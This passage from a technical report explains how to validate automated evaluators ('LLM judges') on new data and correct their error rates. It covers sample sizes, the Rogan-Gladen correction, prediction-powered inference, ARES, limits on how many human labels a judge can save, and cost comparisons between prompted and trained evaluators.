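Šuppa and Kopčan tested the published methods in the settings their labels came from, so the study measures the gain from training but not how much a trained evaluator loses in a new setting. Across the 38 sets with a trained method, the median gain over the prompt was about 15 points on metrics scaled to 100. This figure is rough because it mixes different metrics and the sample overrepresents hard cases. If a prompt did equally well everywhere, a trained evaluator with that gain would have to lose more than 15 points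 in a new setting before the prompt overtook it. The out-of-date mathematics judges lost far less than that, while the judges that relied on where an agent's reasoning stopped mostly lost far more.

The stance task gives slight evidence about input shift. The trained method led the prompt by 20.5 points in the version where the test tweets concern targets that did not appear in training, and by 18.8 in the version where whole topics are new. New topics barely reduced its lead, perhaps because the annotators' idea of a "neutral" tweet stayed the same. None of the 46 sets changes the labelling rule after training, the case in which a prompt should have its greatest advantage.

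All the data are also in English, although one study on German data had a similar result. In *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) sorted people's reasons for taking part in a survey into 22 categories. They tried three language models with several kinds of prompt, and only a fine-tuned GPT-4o reached satisfactory accuracy.

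## Checking and correcting an evaluator in a new setting

Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description how well a prompt would do on it. The same problem arises when a prompted or trained evaluator is moved to a new setting. Good results in earlier settings don't guarantee good results in the next, as WildGuard's very different scores on two sets of refusals showed. The evaluator's output alone isn't enough to judge its accuracy. If it flags fewer posts than before, the posts may be cleaner or it may be missing more of the bad ones. Someone has to label a sample from the new setting and compare those labels with the evaluator's output.

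### How many labels a check needs

If an evaluator has accuracy a and people label n random items, the 95% margin of error on the measured accuracy is about

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

| Labels | Margin at 80% accuracy (points) | Margin at 95% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 800 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. With 200 labels, a team can easily tell that an evaluator's accuracy has dropped from 80% to 65%, but not that it has dropped to 77%. The sample has to be random, and nobody should have used it to choose the prompt or the threshold, because the measured accuracy would then be too high.

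Comparing two evaluators on the same items can take fewer labels than these margins suggest. Suppose each gives a yes/no verdict on the same 200 items, and the first gets 160 right and the second 168. Where they give the same verdict, both are right or both are wrong, so those items don't affect the difference. If they disagree on only 10 items and the second is right on 9 of them, its 4-point lead has a margin of error of about 3 points. If they disagree on 60 and the second is right on 34, the lead is the same but the margin is 7.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance. A team that only wants to know which evaluator is better can run both first and label only the items on which they disagree.

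### Totals and single verdicts

Labels on a sample can correct a total without showing which of the other verdicts are wrong. This can be enough for a researcher who reports how often a chatbot refuses, but a platform that removes posts needs each verdict to be right. If an evaluator flags 1,000 posts and a labelled sample suggests that 30% of the flags are mistakes, the platform can estimate that about 700 were justified, but it still doesn't know which of the unlabelled posts to restore.

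Improving individual verdicts requires a better evaluator or a person to review the doubtful cases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a way to find such cases, using a predictor trained on a judge's internal state to anticipate when the judge will mark an answer unfairly low. The more complex of its two predictors scored 0.93 (1 is perfect) on material like its training data and 0.75 on three unfamiliar benchmarks. A prompted language model scored 0.63. Like other trained evaluators, the predictor did worse on unfamiliar material, but it still clearly outperformed the prompted model.

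Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that leaving doubtful cases out of a total introduces a new bias if the judge's tendency to abstain is related to how well the evaluated system performs.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

Two numbers describe the errors of an evaluator that flags items. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that it flags, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that it leaves alone. The flagged items include both correct flags and false alarms:

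flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. Suppose an evaluator flags 20% of replies as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The true rate is then 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%.

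If the evaluator moves to a setting where its specificity is 0.95 and again flags 20%, the true rate is 0.15/0.75, or 20%. The flagged rate is already correct because the false alarms happen to equal the misses. A team that reused the old correction would change it to 14.3%. Corrections, like evaluators, therefore need labels from the new setting.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the rate at which the two kinds of error cancel:

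(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

The uncorrected figure is too high on average below this rate and too low above it. In the first setting the balance point is 33%, so the evaluator overestimates how often rare problems occur and underestimates how often common ones do. The paper also shows that the correction needs far more labels when the evaluator is close to guessing. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the number of labels needed to be sure of reducing the bias grows in proportion to 2q/(2q − 1)². About 39 times as many labels are needed at q = 0.55 as at q = 0.90.

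The correction can be imprecise even with a good evaluator. In the first setting, a random sample of 200 labels would contain only about 29 harmful replies for estimating sensitivity. The corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with about 5 from counting the harmful replies among the 200. The correction is more useful when the team can apply the same sensitivity and specificity estimates to many later batches from the same setting. The true rate may change from batch to batch as long as the evaluator's error rates stay the same.

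Rare events are harder still to correct for, because the corrected rate depends almost entirely on the judge's specificity. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of whether AI models seek power, applied this correction after its judge flagged 51 of 2,800 runs (1.8%). Even if a judge made no mistakes on 200 labelled benign runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, enough to produce 42 of the 51 flags. Reading all 51 flagged runs would show how many were false alarms, but not how many cases the judge missed.

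A team that only needs a pass or fail can move the pass mark instead of correcting the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses

adjusted limit = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × original limit

If a chatbot may give harmful replies at most 10% of the time, the evaluator from the first setting should flag at most 17% of its replies. The paper estimates the evaluator's two error rates from a small labelled set.

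### Corrections for each system

An evaluator's errors can also differ between two systems in the same setting. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of one system's answers, its estimate of that system's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement alone guarantees the order of two systems only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95% agreement, the gap must exceed 10 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement would have to exceed 99% on each model.

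Errors this unfavourable may be unusual, but a judge weaker than the systems it ranks can reverse their order completely. Suppose a model marks multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own, and every system it evaluates correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best system ranks last.

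### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates an evaluator's average error directly. It works in four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. The judge marks all 10,000 items and passes 70%.
2. People label a random 200 of them and pass 64%.
3. The judge's pass rate on the same 200 items is 72%, so it seems to be 8 points too generous.
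4. Subtracting 8 points from 70% gives a corrected rate of 62%.

People's labels alone would give 64%. The corrected figure is usually closer to the truth because it also uses the judge's verdicts on the other items. In this example, the judge passed 72% of the sample and 70% of all items, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest.

The improvement depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 3.4 points for the 200 human labels alone. For the corrected rate it is

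√((d − b²)/n + p(1 − p)/N)

where d is the share of labelled items on which they disagree, b is the judge's average error, p is its overall pass rate, and n and N are the numbers of labelled and judged items. If they disagree on 16% of the labelled items, the result is √((0.16 − 0.0064)/200 + 0.21/10,000), or 2.8 points. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 292 labels.

If they disagreed on more than about 23% of the items, the corrected rate would be less precise than the human labels alone. A weighted version avoids this by using only part of the judge's information when the judge is poor. Its estimate is

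λ × corrected rate + (1 − λ) × human rate

With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone, although in practice λ has to come from the same small sample. In the example, the best λ is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 62.6% and lowers the standard error to about 2.6 points.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that PPI doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. For the evaluator that flagged 20% of replies, 200 random labels would give PPI a margin of about 4.6 points, slightly smaller than the margin from the labels alone and clearly smaller than the one from the other correction. PPI also works for scores, such as essay marks. But it corrects for the evaluator's average error, which depends on the mix of good and bad items, so the correction can become wrong when the true rate changes, even if sensitivity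 and specificity do not.

There also have to be enough labels. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 labelled items before it reports statistics from a judge. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference, tests with the PPI correction kept to their intended false positive rate, while ordinary tests on the judge's raw scores did not.

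Tests on small samples can still find differences that don't exist. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) simulated comparisons of two equally good systems with 20 labelled items. A standard PPI test that should find a false difference 5% of the time did so up to 12.3% of the time. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the score differences to estimate how large a gap chance can produce.

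### An early system built on this correction

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) combines trained judges with PPI to evaluate question-answering systems that retrieve a passage and then write an answer from it. Three separate judges, each a DeBERTa encoder, assess whether the passage is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. A language model writes the training examples from the new setting's documents, so people only have to supply a few example questions and a labelled set for the PPI correction.

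The main test used nine mock systems with true success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Kendall correlation to measure how well each method recovered the systems' true order. Averaged over six datasets and two criteria, the trained judges scored 0.88 uncorrected and 0.92 when corrected with 300 labels. Few-shot GPT-3.5 with the same correction scored 0.86. Ranking the systems from 1,350 human labels, 150 for each system, gave 0.83.

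This test favoured a shared correction. The mock systems contained the same kinds of right and wrong examples in different proportions, so the judge's error rates were probably similar for all of them. The method also did well on real systems, with average correlations of 0.91 for passages and 0.97 for answers.

Fewer human labels gave much worse rankings. On one dataset, the correlation for passage relevance was 0.44 with 25 to 100 labels, 0.72 with 150 and 0.89 with 300. Replacing the human labels with GPT-4's lowered the correlation in five of six comparisons.

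Saad-Falcon and colleagues also moved the judges to other datasets. In one case accuracy on answer relevance was only 28.4%, yet the ranking correlation was 0.89. A judge that wrongly rejects most good answers can still rank systems well if it accepts more answers from the better ones, though its verdicts on single answers would be useless. Larger changes of setting ruined the ranking as well as the accuracy, with correlations of 0.33 in other languages and 0.28 on computer code.

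### How many labels a judge can save

ARES needed 78% fewer labels than the human-only ranking, partly because one labelled set served nine systems. Dorner and colleagues asked how much a judge can save when each system needs its own correction. They proved that no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Running the judge on more items can't raise this limit.

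If the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. Even if the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, its 10 mistakes are all rejections of right answers, so half of its rejections are false. ρ² is then 0.44, and 100 labels with the judge are worth at most 180 without it.

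High agreement with people doesn't ensure that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people on 95% of answers, but people still have to label just as many.

The proof covers yes/no verdicts, random samples and judges at least as accurate as a coin toss. A judge that gives probabilities can do somewhat better, but Dorner and colleagues found a similar limit for PPI with these judges. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, yes/no judges stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

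The limit is looser when judging is easier than the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, each label could in principle be as useful as up to four labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues note that a specialised evaluator with plenty of training data might make each label as useful as more than two, even for leading models. Training an evaluator can therefore improve its verdicts and reduce the number of labels needed for later measurements.

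### Savings in translation

Gao and colleagues measured the savings for translation metrics in August 2026. They used PPI to estimate the difference in quality between two translation systems, and calculated

share of labels saved ≈ ρ²

where ρ is now the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones, segment by segment. They averaged ρ² over all pairs of systems. On six datasets from the WMT contests of 2022 to 2024, the best metric saved between 9.3% and 18.6% of the human ratings. Each of these metrics was a trained one. The table shows the three datasets on which they also tested versions of the prompted metric GEMBA, with savings in percent.

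| Dataset | Best metric | COMET | CometKiwi | GEMBA, prompted | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6 (CometKiwi) | 14.9 | 18.6 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1 (CometKiwi-XXL) | 9.6 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4 (MetricX-24) | 11.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

CometKiwi ranked first on one dataset and 22nd of 25 on another. COMET's savings varied less, and GEMBA's stayed between 6% and 9%. Choosing a metric, like correcting it, therefore requires labels from the new setting. All six datasets are older than WMT25, where newer prompted models did well, so these figures don't show how much those models would save.

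The savings are small partly because the metrics track the difference in quality between two translations less closely than the quality of each one. Both systems should still translate the same texts, because using different texts raised the variance of the corrected estimates by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

A small saving is still better than skipping the human ratings. With GEMBA alone, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

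### Costs over several settings

Whether a team prompts or fine-tunes its evaluators, it has to pay for labels to check them in every setting. Fine-tuning adds the cost of training labels and computing. Singh and colleagues found that trained judges lose accuracy when newer systems arrive, so fine-tuning also requires upkeep. But a small trained model is usually cheaper to run than a large prompted one.

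If T is the total number of items across all settings, and each setting needs its own trained evaluator, the two approaches cost the same at

K = T × (prompt's running cost per item − trained model's running cost per item) / extra cost of training per setting

In an example with invented prices, a team evaluates a million items a year. The prompted model costs 1 cent per item, the trained one costs 0.05 cents, and human labels cost $2 each. Both approaches need 200 labels per setting for the check, and training needs another 500 labels and $5 of computing. One refresh during the year repeats the training cost, bringing it to $2,010 per setting.

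| Settings | Prompted, total cost | Trained, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,400 | $2,910 |
| 4 | $11,600 | $10,140 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $12,550 |
| 10 | $14,000 | $24,600 |

The break-even is at 4.7 settings, so training is cheaper for up to four settings and prompting is cheaper for five or more. Doubling the number of items roughly doubles the break-even. If every new setting brought its own 250,000 items, training would always be cheaper, because its savings on running costs would grow with the cost of labels.

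Prices can change the answer. Šuppa and Kopčan paid roughly $0.05 per 1,000 items for Jev. At that price, a million items would cost $50, less than the training labels for a single setting. Training would then be worthwhile only for greater accuracy, which this comparison leaves out. In Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, 500 labels closed more than half of the gap to the published systems.

Labels can also cost much less than $2. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce JudgeLM's training labels for about 4 cents each. At that price, the example's break-even point rises to 190 settings. However, the trained evaluator would also learn GPT-4's mistakes, and the check would still need human labels.

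Running costs are the least stable part of the calculation. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting a cheap judge's bias cost less than using a leading model to get rankings of the same quality. It presents the exact saving as a figure for one point in time, because prompt length, hidden reasoning and price changes can all alter the cost ratio.
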